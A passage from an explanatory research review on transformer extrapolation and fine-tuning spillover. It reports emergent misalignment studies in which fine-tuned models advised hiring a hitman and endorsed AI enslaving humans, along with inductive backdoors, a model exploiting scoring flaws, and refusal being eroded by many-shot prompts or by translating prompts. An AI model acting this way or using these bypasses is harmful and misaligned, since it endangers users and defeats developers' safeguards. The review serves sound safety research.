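The error curves also support this account. On unfamiliar functions, the error of the transformers trained on linear functions and on squared inputs peaked at exactly 20 examples. Linear regression with 20 coefficients has the same peak, because 20 coefficients are just enough to fit 20 examples exactly, and they may have to be very large to do so.

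The results of Garg and colleagues also fit this pattern. They trained a transformer on two-layer ReLU networks and tested it on linear functions. With 100 examples in the prompt, its error was 0.01, compared with 0.003 for a ReLU network fitted to the same examples and zero for least squares.

Wang and colleagues also argue that a transformer trained on several function classes favours the one that gives the lowest error on the new task. This rule does not distinguish between two classes that fit the examples equally well and differ only outside the examples' range.

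### Does the transformer run least squares?

Because the transformers' errors were close to those of least squares, some researchers proposed that training produces a general regression algorithm. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer with suitable weights can approximate least squares, but training may not produce those weights.

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested whether transformers do least squares regression in context by training one on inputs that varied in only 10 of 20 perpendicular directions. Least squares works equally well whichever directions the inputs vary in, but the transformer failed when the test inputs also varied in the other ten. Part of the reason may be that the weights applied to those ten directions receive no gradient during training and so keep values unrelated to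 the task.

Garg and colleagues had made the opposite change. They trained their transformer on inputs that varied in all 20 directions and tested it on inputs that varied in only ten, and its error after 40 examples stayed at about 0.0006. Inputs that vary in fewer directions than the training inputs are much easier for the transformer than inputs that vary in new directions.

Hill and colleagues got similar results when they restricted the coefficients instead of the inputs. Ten of the directions then never affect the output during training, so ignoring them is the best strategy for the training prompts. This strategy fails only when a new function depends on those directions.

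In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that transformers can generalise to new functions if the training functions are varied enough. Each of their linear functions had ten coefficients, which formed a unit vector. They trained the transformers only on functions whose vectors lay within an angle φ of a fixed direction, then tested them at all angles.

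When φ was below about 120°, the transformers predicted well only for functions inside the training range. Above that threshold, they did about equally well at every angle, even for vectors pointing almost directly away from the centre of the range. The threshold stayed near 120° for transformers with two, three or ten layers, and for functions with different numbers of coefficients. Vectors within 120° of the centre make up 75% of the possible directions in three dimensions but about 94% in ten, so the threshold does not correspond to a fixed share of the functions. Noise in the outputs raised the threshold to about 135°.

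The number of training functions also mattered. Transformers trained on only a few functions spread over a wide range of angles failed even on new functions inside that range.

The specialised transformers did better than least squares when the prompt contained few examples. Coefficients that always lie near a known direction can be estimated from fewer examples. An ideal predictor for the training functions would make full use of this restriction and never infer coefficients outside the training range. Goddard and colleagues point out that the transformers generalised beyond that range because they did not match this ideal.

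These results are compatible with those of Hill and colleagues, because their training data did not vary at all in half of the directions, whereas even a narrow cone of vectors varies a little in all ten.

Even the transformers that generalise give only approximate answers. *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues) found that their mean squared error stopped improving at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than simple gradient descent. A follow-up, *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), says it is still unclear whether findings from simplified transformers apply to standard ones.

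*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports a trained transformer that uses the exact least squares formula, but the transformer had a simplified form of attention and was trained to output the least squares estimate itself. The review *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the mechanism of in-context regression as unsettled. On present evidence, standard transformers learn an approximate form of regression that works beyond the training functions only if those functions vary in enough directions.

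### Frozen pretrained models

Aguilar and colleagues tested two larger pretrained systems without changing their weights. TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of synthetic tables, takes a table of inputs and outputs as its prompt and predicts the outputs for new rows. TimesFM is a transformer trained to forecast the next values in a series.

The examples came from either the sine function or its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, between −π and π. The table gives the errors against each function between π and 3π.

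| Model | Examples from | Added features | Error against sine | Error against polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | Sine | None | 226.2% | 101.0% |
| TabPFN | Sine | sin x, cos x | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM | Sine | None | 8.9% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM | Sine | sin x, cos x | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| TabPFN | Polynomial | None | 224.0% | 101.0% |
| TimesFM | Polynomial | None | 9.5% | 99.8% |

Adding sin x and cos x as inputs greatly reduced TabPFN's error because these features turn extrapolation into interpolation. TabPFN could already fit the wave, but it required suitable inputs to do so outside the training range.

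TimesFM continued the sine fairly well without these features, but it also forecast a sine when the examples came from the polynomial. The two sets of examples are almost identical, so similar forecasts are expected. The examples covered only one period, so they never showed the wave repeating. The tendency to forecast a repeating wave must therefore come from TimesFM itself, most likely from its pretraining, since repeating patterns are common in time series and ninth-degree polynomials are rare.

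We can describe such a preference in Bayesian terms, as *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) does for in-context regression in general. The pretraining functions act as a *prior*, a set of initial probabilities that the examples in the prompt update. Suppose a forecaster initially considers the sine 1,000 times as likely as the polynomial and assumes noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A hundred examples from the polynomial would typically reduce those odds by a factor of only 3.6, so the sine would remain about 280 times as likely. The forecaster would therefore extrapolate using the sine and make large errors.

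TabPFN instead tends to predict values near the outputs in its prompt. Aguilar and colleagues also gave it the logarithms of the x² data described earlier, which linear regression extrapolated well. TabPFN's error was 85.4%, little better than always predicting the value at the edge of the training range. With the same transformation, TimesFM's error was 28.3%.

Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *From Tables to Time*, similarly found that TabPFN-v2 handled repeating patterns well but could not continue a linear or exponential trend beyond the range of outputs in its prompt. They used it for forecasting by adding sines and cosines of the time as features. Some had calendar periods, such as a day or a year, and a Fourier transform of the past values supplied others automatically. With these features, the frozen model matched some much larger forecasting models on a benchmark of 97 tasks.

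A newer version of TabPFN follows trends better. *TabularMath* (2026) tested TabPFN v2.5 on tables built from 100 families of school mathematics problems, with some test answers larger than any in the prompt. The median R² was 0.76 on these larger answers and 0.999 on ordinary test rows. Always predicting the largest answer in the prompt gave −1.67 on the larger answers. TabPFN's predictions for them were usually approximate, and only 7.8% were correct.

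Language models can also perform a familiar task instead of the one shown in the prompt. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, a small language model released in 2024, examples in which the correct answer was a word's antonym spelled backwards. The model more often reversed the original word, probably a more common task in its training text. They also tested it on a random rule that assigned words to ten labels, and its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. A small transformer trained specifically on rules of that kind could learn them from the prompt.

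## Why fine-tuning on a few points changes the function elsewhere

Fine-tuning, unlike in-context learning, changes a network's weights. Each weight usually affects the output at many inputs, so adjusting the weights to change the output at a few inputs also changes it at others. *Spillover* is the change that fine-tuning causes at inputs the designer did not mean to affect.

The line f(x) = θx has one weight. To raise the output at x = 1 by 0.1, training has to raise θ by 0.1, which raises the output at x = 100 by 10. This small change in θ changes the output at x = 100 a hundred times as much as at x = 1, even though x = 100 is far from the edited point.

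With two inputs, fine-tuning at one point can leave the output at some other points unchanged. Let f(x₁, x₂) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and suppose we train f to raise its output at (1, 0) by 0.1. Only θ₁ affects the output there, so gradient descent does not change θ₂, and the output at (0, 100) stays the same. If we instead raise the output at (1, 1) by 0.1, gradient descent increases both weights by 0.05, and the output at (0, 100) rises by 5.

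All three results follow from one formula. In a model that is a weighted sum of fixed features, if gradient descent raises the output at a single input x′ by δ, the output at any other input x changes by

δ · K(x, x′) / K(x′, x′),

where K is the neural tangent kernel, which here is just the dot product of the features at x and x′.

Raising θ₁ alone by 0.1 would be a more local edit at (1, 1), but it would move the weights a distance of 0.1. Gradient descent finds the shortest move that fits, so it raises both weights by 0.05, which moves them only 0.071. The smallest change to the weights is therefore not always the most local change to the function.

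### Tangent-space overlap

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, extend this reasoning to several examples and to nonlinear networks. Let ∇f(x) again be the list of derivatives of the output at x with respect to the weights, at their values before fine-tuning. For fine-tuning inputs x₁ to xₘ, the *fine-tuning tangent space* contains every weight change of the form

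a₁∇f(x₁) + a₂∇f(x₂) + … + aₘ∇f(xₘ).

The first step of gradient descent always lies in this space, because the gradient of the loss is a sum of this kind.

We next choose a distribution of evaluation inputs, on which the function should stay as it was. For any weight change v of length 1 in the tangent space, the average of (∇f(x) · v)² over these inputs measures how strongly a move along v affects the outputs there. The *tangent-space overlap* γ is the square root of the smallest such average over all such v.

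Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half the average squared change in the output on the evaluation inputs. They prove that it is at least

c · (γ‖r‖/σ)².

Here ‖r‖ is the total size of the edits, the square root of the sum of their squares. The number σ is the most that a weight change of length 1 can alter the m fine-tuning outputs, combined in the same way. The constant c is positive but unspecified, although for linear models it can be ½. In the three examples above, with edits of 0.1, the bound is then exact:

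| Edited input | Evaluation input | γ | σ | Change, 0.1γ/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 100) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 100) | 70.7 | 1.41 | 5 |

The proof first bounds how far the weights must move. A weight change of length 1 alters the fine-tuning outputs by at most σ, so the weights must move at least ‖r‖/σ to fit the new labels. In a linear model, that move lies entirely in the fine-tuning tangent space, because gradient descent only adds up multiples of the gradients at the fine-tuning inputs. By the definition of overlap, each unit of movement in that space changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ (as a root mean square). Fine-tuning therefore changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ‖r‖/σ.

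In a nonlinear network, the gradients change as the weights move, which adds two errors. Part of the weight change falls outside the original tangent space, and the outputs no longer change in exact proportion to the weights. Both errors shrink with the square of the edit's size, while the main effect shrinks only in proportion to it, so the main effect dominates for small enough edits, though with a smaller c.

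Theorists call training "lazy" when the weights hardly move, and they normally use this property to prove that training converges. Awasthi and colleagues use it to explain why an edit has side effects. If the weights stay near their starting point, fine-tuning has to make the edit through the original gradients, which also changes whatever else those gradients affect.

A linear model with d inputs gives a sense of scale. Suppose the fine-tuning inputs are normally distributed around zero with equal variance in every direction, and the evaluation inputs have s times that variance. With m edits of typical size δ, the lower bound is proportional to

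s · m · δ² / d.

So spillover grows with the number of edits and the spread of the evaluation inputs, and shrinks as the model gains inputs. The formula holds only while m is much smaller than d.

The bound weakens with more examples, because γ is a minimum over all directions in the tangent space and each new example adds directions. Suppose the fine-tuning inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every evaluation input has the form (0, x₂). Changing θ₁ doesn't affect the outputs at the evaluation inputs, so γ is zero and the theorem's lower bound on spillover is also zero. But an edit that raises the output at (0, 1) by 0.1 still raises it at (0, 100) by 10, so a low overlap doesn't show that an edit is safe.

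The theorem also assumes squared loss, plain gradient descent and small edits. The smaller the overlap, the smaller the edits have to be for the proof to work.

### Spillover in small networks

Awasthi and colleagues tested the explanation on a linear model, a two-layer ReLU network and a network with one attention layer followed by a small feedforward network. Each input was a sequence of five vectors of 80 numbers. They pretrained the models on 5,000 examples from a balanced mixture of two populations of inputs, A and B, with labels from a random network. They then shifted the labels of 8 to 100 examples from A, fine-tuned on those alone, and measured the average squared change in the output on 1,000 new inputs from B. They ran 40 trials per condition.

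In one set of experiments, the vectors in each population lay close to a six-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces shared between none and all six of their directions. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the changes on B were:

| Model | No shared directions | Six shared directions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| Attention | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

Between these extremes, spillover rose with the measured tangent-space overlap. Distance can't explain the difference, because the average squared distance between an input from A and one from B is the same however many directions A and B share.

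The label shifts had a mean square of about 0.16, judging from the formula that generated them, so with six shared directions the outputs on B changed about as much as the labels on A had. In that condition A and B are the same population, so the measured spillover is ordinary generalisation to new inputs of the same kind. Whether that change is desirable depends on the purpose of the edit.

In the other set, both populations had the same centre, but B was more spread out, with up to 80 times the variance of A (64 times according to the paper's appendix). Spillover grew as B's points spread farther from the edited points. This happens in the linear model because tripling an input triples the change in its output, as in f(x) = θx. Distant inputs are therefore not necessarily safe, but greater distance does not always bring more spillover, since inputs that lie farther away in a direction the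 edit does not use are unaffected.

An obvious remedy is to penalise the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones. With 100 fine-tuning examples and the attention network, this penalty substantially reduced the movement of the weights, but spillover remained large where the overlap was large. The two-input model shows why. With a penalty of strength λ, an edit of size δ at x′ moves the weights by

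δx′ / (‖x′‖² + λ).

The penalty shortens this move without changing its direction. Setting λ = 2 halves both the edit at (1, 1), from 0.1 to 0.05, and the spillover at (0, 100), from 5 to 2.5.

The experiments went slightly beyond the theorem because they used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In a check that B was not simply hard to learn, the attention network trained on edited examples from both populations and fitted both well.

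### A known function in a language model

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, found much more drastic spillover in a language model that had learned a simple function, which takes a point and a trigger word and returns one of three colours. The words came from seven categories. Six of them, including animals, foods and positive emotions, shared one rule for turning points into colours, while the seventh, random strings of characters, followed another. After training on 12 words per category, Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, got every test right, including those with new points and new words.

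They then fine-tuned it on nine new words for positive emotions, with 20 points each and the colours swapped. The model learned the swap, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero, even on the random strings.

The fine-tuning examples were consistent with this outcome, because a model that swaps the colours for every word fits them as well as one that does so only for positive emotions. The same ambiguity exists between the sine and its Taylor polynomial, except that here the original model already had the right answers elsewhere and fine-tuning overwrote them.

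### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a large language model on a narrow task can change its answers to questions that seem unrelated to it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The requests did not mention security, and the answers did not mention the flaw.

On new coding requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In some, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in one it advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

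To measure it, they had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and left out the incoherent ones. On eight selected questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The rate also depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites a rate of 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

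Training on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the code matters as well as the code itself. In terms of the spillover bound, part of the reason might be that a model already expects insecure code after a request for it, so training changes the model less.

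The format of the question also affects how a fine-tuned model answers. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences that GPT-4o had produced under an instruction to be "evil and misaligned". The training data left out this instruction but often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The resulting models gave the most misaligned answers when the question's layout resembled that of the training data. Requiring answers as Python code also raised the rate of misaligned answers in all the models trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected.

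Stopping training early does not let a model fully learn the narrow skill without the broad change. Versions of an open model with 32 billion weights, trained on either secure or insecure code, began to differ in their coding before step 40 and in their answers to other questions after about step 40. But their coding kept improving well past that point, so a model stopped at step 40 would have learned the task only partly.

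Spillover can also include behavior that none of the training examples show. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century. In another experiment, they trained a model on the goals of the protective Terminator from the later films. When the prompt set the year to 1984, as in the first film, where the Terminator is the villain, the model sometimes adopted the goal of killing the person it had learned to protect.

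The model favoured "kill" over "defend" even though the training made "protect" more likely. This result depended on what the model had learned about the films before fine-tuning. A different continuation would also have fitted that knowledge, since one of the later films shows a protective Terminator in 1984. The spillover theorem puts a lower limit on how much the outputs change, but it does not predict what the new outputs will be.

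### Do the gradients overlap in language models?

Awasthi and colleagues call tangent-space overlap a plausible explanation for both phenomena and say it still needs detailed study in real language models. Read literally, their bound hardly applies to these cases. It concerns few examples, but Betley and colleagues used 6,000, each with many words to predict. A minimum over so many directions could easily be close to zero. The bound also assumes squared loss, while language models normally train with cross-entropy.

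It is also uncertain how lazy the fine-tuning of large language models is. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it with a fixed neural tangent kernel, but adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights to make that description hold.

It is easier to test the underlying idea that gradients on narrow data overlap with gradients on unrelated answers. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compared the gradient of each training example with the gradients of harmful answers that the fine-tuned model had given. In a Mistral model, insecure-code examples had higher similarity scores than other training examples in 86.5% of comparisons. In a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The test could only be run after the model had given harmful answers, so it traced the misalignment back to the training data but did not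 predict it.

Nadaf did attempt a forecast, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The measure was the model's preference for prewritten misaligned answers over aligned ones, on questions unrelated to the training data. Nadaf calculated how far the very first step of fine-tuning would raise this preference, by comparing the direction of the step with the gradient of the preference. A cosine of 1 would mean that they point the same way:

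| Direction of the first step | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Random | 0.0000029 |

Real text of any kind therefore overlaps with misaligned answers thousands of times more than a random direction does, which supports the geometric picture. But harmless chat overlaps slightly more than insecure code, so overlap alone does not explain why insecure code is harmful. In a finer comparison using identical code, the first step raised the preference more when the request was innocent than when it was educational, by about 7% of the shared effect.

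The forecast continued to track the actual changes over 375 steps, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 across groups of questions. But Nadaf attributes most of this correlation to how easily the preference shifts on some questions under any training. The models' free-form answers also did not follow the expected order. Between 1.8% and 5.2% were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Betley and colleagues found the opposite order in GPT-4o.

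Measuring similarity by the network's internal activity gives better forecasts of where fine-tuning will change its answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded activity in the middle layers of several open models before fine-tuning. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured the distance (one minus the cosine) between that prompt's activity and the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

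These correlations somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they were calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using the best layer in each model. When Li and colleagues paraphrased the same eight questions or added random characters to them, the rate of harmful answers varied greatly, but distance hardly predicted the variation (correlations from −0.23 to +0.07).

This is compatible with the small-network experiments, where distance was a poor guide, because the two studies measured distance differently. Awasthi and colleagues used the raw inputs, while Li and colleagues used the network's internal activity. The derivatives of the output with respect to the last layer's weights are exactly the activities that feed into that layer, so inputs with similar activity there also have similar gradients for those weights. Similarity in middle-layer activity is a rougher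 substitute for similarity in gradients. Li and colleagues leave a comparison with gradient-based measures to later work.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a related pattern. Fine-tuning tended to shift the internal activity on training and test prompts in similar ways when the two occupied overlapping subspaces.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model (2026)* deliberately changed how similar a model's answers were in and out of character. It fine-tuned the model under an instruction to play a character, such as a competitor, and measured how far the new behaviour also appeared without that instruction. The behaviour spread more widely if the model had first learned to answer in character much as it answers by default. The gap between results with and without the instruction shrank in all nine conditions, for example from 34.6 to 2.0 percentage points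 when the competitor learned to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although it concerns similarity of outputs and does not measure gradients.

### Personas as an alternative explanation

Another explanation is that language models may learn to represent different kinds of authors and characters before fine-tuning, because their training text comes from many kinds. Fine-tuning on sabotaged code would then strengthen the representation of a malicious author, which would affect answers on every topic.

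Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues looked for such representations in OpenAI models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026). They found a "toxic persona" feature, which is a pattern of internal activity. Training on insecure code strengthened it, and it then also appeared when the models answered questions unrelated to code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart, as well as moving it towards a darker one.

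Nadaf tested the persona explanation by manipulating the model's internal activity. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model the same answers with the speaker described as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences in four unrelated subject areas lay largely in one small subspace. Removing that subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding activity in the first subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

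The preventive intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the data were meant to teach, so it may have worked partly by stopping the model from learning the task. All the measurements come from a single model.

Li and colleagues dispute that emergent misalignment is a general change of character. In their fine-tuned models, harmfulness fell as prompts got further from the training data (an average correlation of −0.75). When they instead instructed the original models to be evil, harmfulness on the same prompts had no consistent relationship with distance (−0.08). The format of the data also mattered. Rewriting medical advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, roughly halved the rate of misalignment on average.

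Studies also disagree about whether different datasets change a model in the same way. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* finds that different harmful tasks produce similar weight updates. Li and colleagues instead compared directions of internal activity. In one model, the directions from training on medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were not (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. A direction common to several datasets may therefore reflect their shared question-and-answer format.

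The persona and gradient explanations are partly compatible. If one internal feature influences answers about both code and marriage, the gradients on those answers will overlap because of that feature. The persona explanation also includes a claim about which feature it is, which helps predict the content of the spillover, as in the bird and Terminator experiments. From the overlap alone, we could predict only that some spillover would occur.

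Both must explain results that depend on incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found at first that a few well-behaved examples reversed the misalignment almost immediately, but most of that recovery came from a difference in answer length. With answer lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Protecting the rest of the function

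Since shorter moves alone do not prevent spillover, a remedy has to change the direction of the move. *Gradient projection* does so by removing the part that would affect the data to be preserved. If g is the gradient on the new examples and p is the gradient on the preserved data, training uses

g − (g · p / ‖p‖²) p.

For the edit at (1, 1), g points along (1, 1). Protecting (0, 100) means choosing p along (0, 1), so the projection leaves only (1, 0). Training then raises θ₁ alone, which completes the edit without changing the function at (0, 100). This is consistent with the spillover theorem because the projected move lies outside the fine-tuning tangent space. For f(x) = θx, g and p point the same way, so the projection leaves nothing. No method can change that function at x = 1 and preserve it at x = 100.

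The alternative is to penalise changes in the output instead of changes in the weights. For a function with a single output, the penalty is λ times the average of

(f(z) − f₀(z))²

over the preserved inputs z, where f₀ is the original model. In the two-input example, even a weak penalty at (0, 100) leads to the fully local edit, because a solution exists that fits the new value without incurring any penalty. With f(x) = θx, the penalty can only trade one error against the other. At λ = 0.0001 it halves both the edit at x = 1 and the spillover at x = 100.

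For language models, the usual form is a KL penalty, which measures how much the new model's next-word probabilities differ from the original's. Azarbal and colleagues compared it with six other methods in two experiments.

In the first, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. The aim was a model that gave bad advice on medical questions and behaved normally otherwise, as a test of whether training can confine a behaviour to one subject. To preserve normal behaviour, the methods could use about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The results were:

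- **Mixing the examples into the training data** slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight improved it, but the model then learned the medical task less well.
- **The KL penalty** and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, gave the best combinations of the two aims.
- **Safe LoRA**, a more elaborate method that restricts weight updates to directions associated with earlier safety training, did worse than the others.

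Every method involved a trade-off between learning the task and preserving the rest, though longer training with the KL penalty reduced it. The difference between mixing and the penalty may come from what each one preserves. Mixing trains the model to give particular answers, which it can learn while changing elsewhere. The penalty limits changes to the model's whole range of probable answers, at least on the preserved prompts.

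Betley and colleagues report an earlier finding by Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues that emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the training examples were insecure code. The failure of simple mixing in the medical experiment fits this finding, because the preserved examples amounted to less than a quarter of the task data and harmful examples still made up more than 80% of the mixture.

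In the second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always right, and the model confirmed it. The model became better at arithmetic, but it also began to confirm wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly when asked directly, including questions about medicine and capital cities. The data to be preserved were corrections of false claims about capital cities.

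Gradient projection gave the best combination here, and the KL penalty also did well, but the ranking is uncertain because there were only six training runs and the error bars were wide. Whether projection works also depends on which directions it removes. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weight gradients instead of from the internal activity, the misalignment rate stayed at about 27%.

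Both remedies act directly only on the inputs the designer chooses to preserve, so any effect on other inputs depends on generalisation. In the arithmetic experiment, only corrections of wrong greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming other wrong ones. Examples from more distant subjects did not help.

The colour function shows the same limit. Adding one word from another category to the fine-tuning data, with its original colours, usually restored the right answers for that word and little else. Adding five words from one category also improved accuracy in categories missing from the data. A single random string, unlike a single word, recovered much of the lost accuracy. Words for negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the edited ones, were the hardest to protect. Accuracy on them rose slowly even with more examples, and the improvement rarely carried over to other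 categories.

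## Fine-tuning a function learner to respect a limit

Developers fine-tune language models to refuse some requests while answering the rest as before. Wilcoxson, Svendgård and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning*, built a small version of this problem in which every correct answer is known. They trained a transformer to infer polynomials from examples in its prompt, then taught it never to output a value above a fixed limit. The limit stands for refusal, since a language model should answer normally unless the answer would be too harmful.

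### The capped polynomials

The polynomials are random combinations of Chebyshev polynomials, which follow the rule

T₀(x) = 1, T₁(x) = x, Tₙ₊₁(x) = 2x·Tₙ(x) − Tₙ₋₁(x).

T₂(x) = 2x² − 1 and T₃(x) = 4x³ − 3x. When x is between −1 and 1, each polynomial also stays between −1 and 1, which keeps their combinations from taking extreme values.

For each training prompt, Wilcoxson and colleagues drew a maximum degree from 0 to 11, coefficients from a standard normal distribution, and inputs uniformly between −1 and 1. The transformer had about 1.2 million weights and trained for three million steps. Given only a few examples, the transformer predicted new polynomials better than a degree-11 least-squares fit. The least-squares fit becomes exact at 12 noiseless examples, and from that point it outperformed the transformer.

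In the capped task, the correct output is min(p(x), 0.5) instead of p(x). Take p(x) = T₁(x) + T₂(x) = 2x² + x − 1:

| x | p(x) | Capped value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The parabola crosses 0.5 at about x = 0.65. The capped function follows it up to that point and is flat from there on.

### Capped examples in the prompt

Wilcoxson and colleagues first gave the pretrained transformer prompts with capped values, which were absent from its training data. Without any change to its weights, its predictions mostly stayed within the cap, and where the function exceeded the cap, they improved as the number of examples grew. For one polynomial of degree four, with 25 examples, nine of them capped, the predictions formed a smoothed version of the capped curve. Where the function was below the cap, predictions were significantly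 worse than with uncapped examples.

The transformer could return to uncapped values where the prompt had no examples nearby, such as near −1 and 1. *PolyGround*, a web page about the same project, also reports that the cap held better at points close to examples.

The parabola above shows why the edges are difficult. If no example has an input above 0.65, none of the values in the prompt are capped, so every example lies exactly on the parabola. A network trained only on polynomials should then predict 2 at x = 1. Even 25 random inputs leave an average gap of about 0.08 at each end, and T₄ rises from about 0 to 1 over that distance.

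Wilcoxson and colleagues conclude that the examples limit the transformer's output without truly teaching it the new behaviour. Ordinary polynomial regression also came close to the capped curve when it had enough examples. The transformer may therefore have been fitting a polynomial with a nearly flat stretch, and only a constant polynomial stays flat beyond the range of the examples.

### Installing the cap and eroding it

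They then fine-tuned a four-layer transformer on capped functions for 150,000 steps, with a loss that penalised errors above the cap especially heavily. The model learned the cap and predicted capped functions better than regression did, most clearly for high-degree polynomials.

They tried to undo this training by filling the prompt with uncapped examples and asking for the value at a point where the polynomial exceeds 0.5. The more uncapped examples the prompt contained, the more likely the transformer was to exceed the cap.

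Language models behave similarly. A long prompt full of examples of a model complying with harmful requests makes a language model more likely to comply, and many examples of a new task in the prompt can teach it that task without fine-tuning. Wilcoxson and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that the behaviour is similar, and that its relevance to language models is not yet established.

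The toy task also differs from refusal, which developers want to hold whatever examples a user supplies. In the toy task, an example with a value of 1.2 proves that the cap does not apply to the function in the prompt, so following the polynomial is sensible. The fine-tuning data contained only capped functions, so it did not determine whether the transformer should still apply the cap to such a prompt.

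### The case for suppression

Fine-tuning might change how a network computes a function, or only which function the network selects. In the second case, the old ability is suppressed but still there.

This idea has a basis in earlier work on in-context regression. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found that a transformer trained on too few linear functions acts like a Bayesian estimator whose prior is the set of training functions. With enough training functions, it instead behaves like ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), which also works for new functions.

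In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) pretrained transformers on a mixture of prompts from functions whose coefficients came either from a fixed list or from a continuous normal distribution. They then fine-tuned the transformers on the fixed list alone. Predictions improved for functions on the list and got worse for the others, mainly when a prompt could plausibly have come from the list.

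They proposed that fine-tuning had biased the transformer's inference towards the list but left its general regression ability largely intact. They tested this with *conjugate prompting*, which changes a prompt so that it looks less like the fine-tuning data but still requires the same ability. For linear functions, they multiplied all the outputs in the prompt by a constant and divided the prediction by the same constant.

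For example, suppose that half of the pretraining functions have a slope of 1 or −1, the other half have slopes drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The prompt contains a single example, x = 1 and y = 0.9. Under an ideal Bayesian predictor, the slope is about 4.6 times as likely to have come from the list of 1 and −1 as from the normal distribution. If fine-tuning multiplies these odds by 1,000, the predictor assigns almost all of the probability to a slope of 1.

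If the output is doubled to 1.8, neither slope on the list comes close, and the odds in favour of the list fall below one in a billion, even with the factor of 1,000. The predictor, with the same weights as for the previous prompt, therefore uses the general method and estimates a slope of 1.78. Half of that is 0.89, close to what the single example suggests.

Rescaling recovered part of the lost performance in the transformers, but a large enough constant also takes the prompt outside the pretraining range.

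For language models, Kotha and colleagues translated prompts into other languages, since most fine-tuning data are in English. With translated prompts, models partly regained the ability to follow examples, which they had lost through instruction tuning, and one model partly regained the reasoning ability it had lost through fine-tuning on code. Translation also made ChatGPT more likely to produce harmful content that its safety training normally suppressed.

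These results are weaker evidence than the regression test because a model may process a French prompt partly through different internal steps, whereas multiplying outputs by two leaves the mathematical problem unchanged. Success in French could therefore mean that fine-tuning damaged the ability in English but not in French. Even then, some part of the model can still do the task.

### Evidence from inside the network

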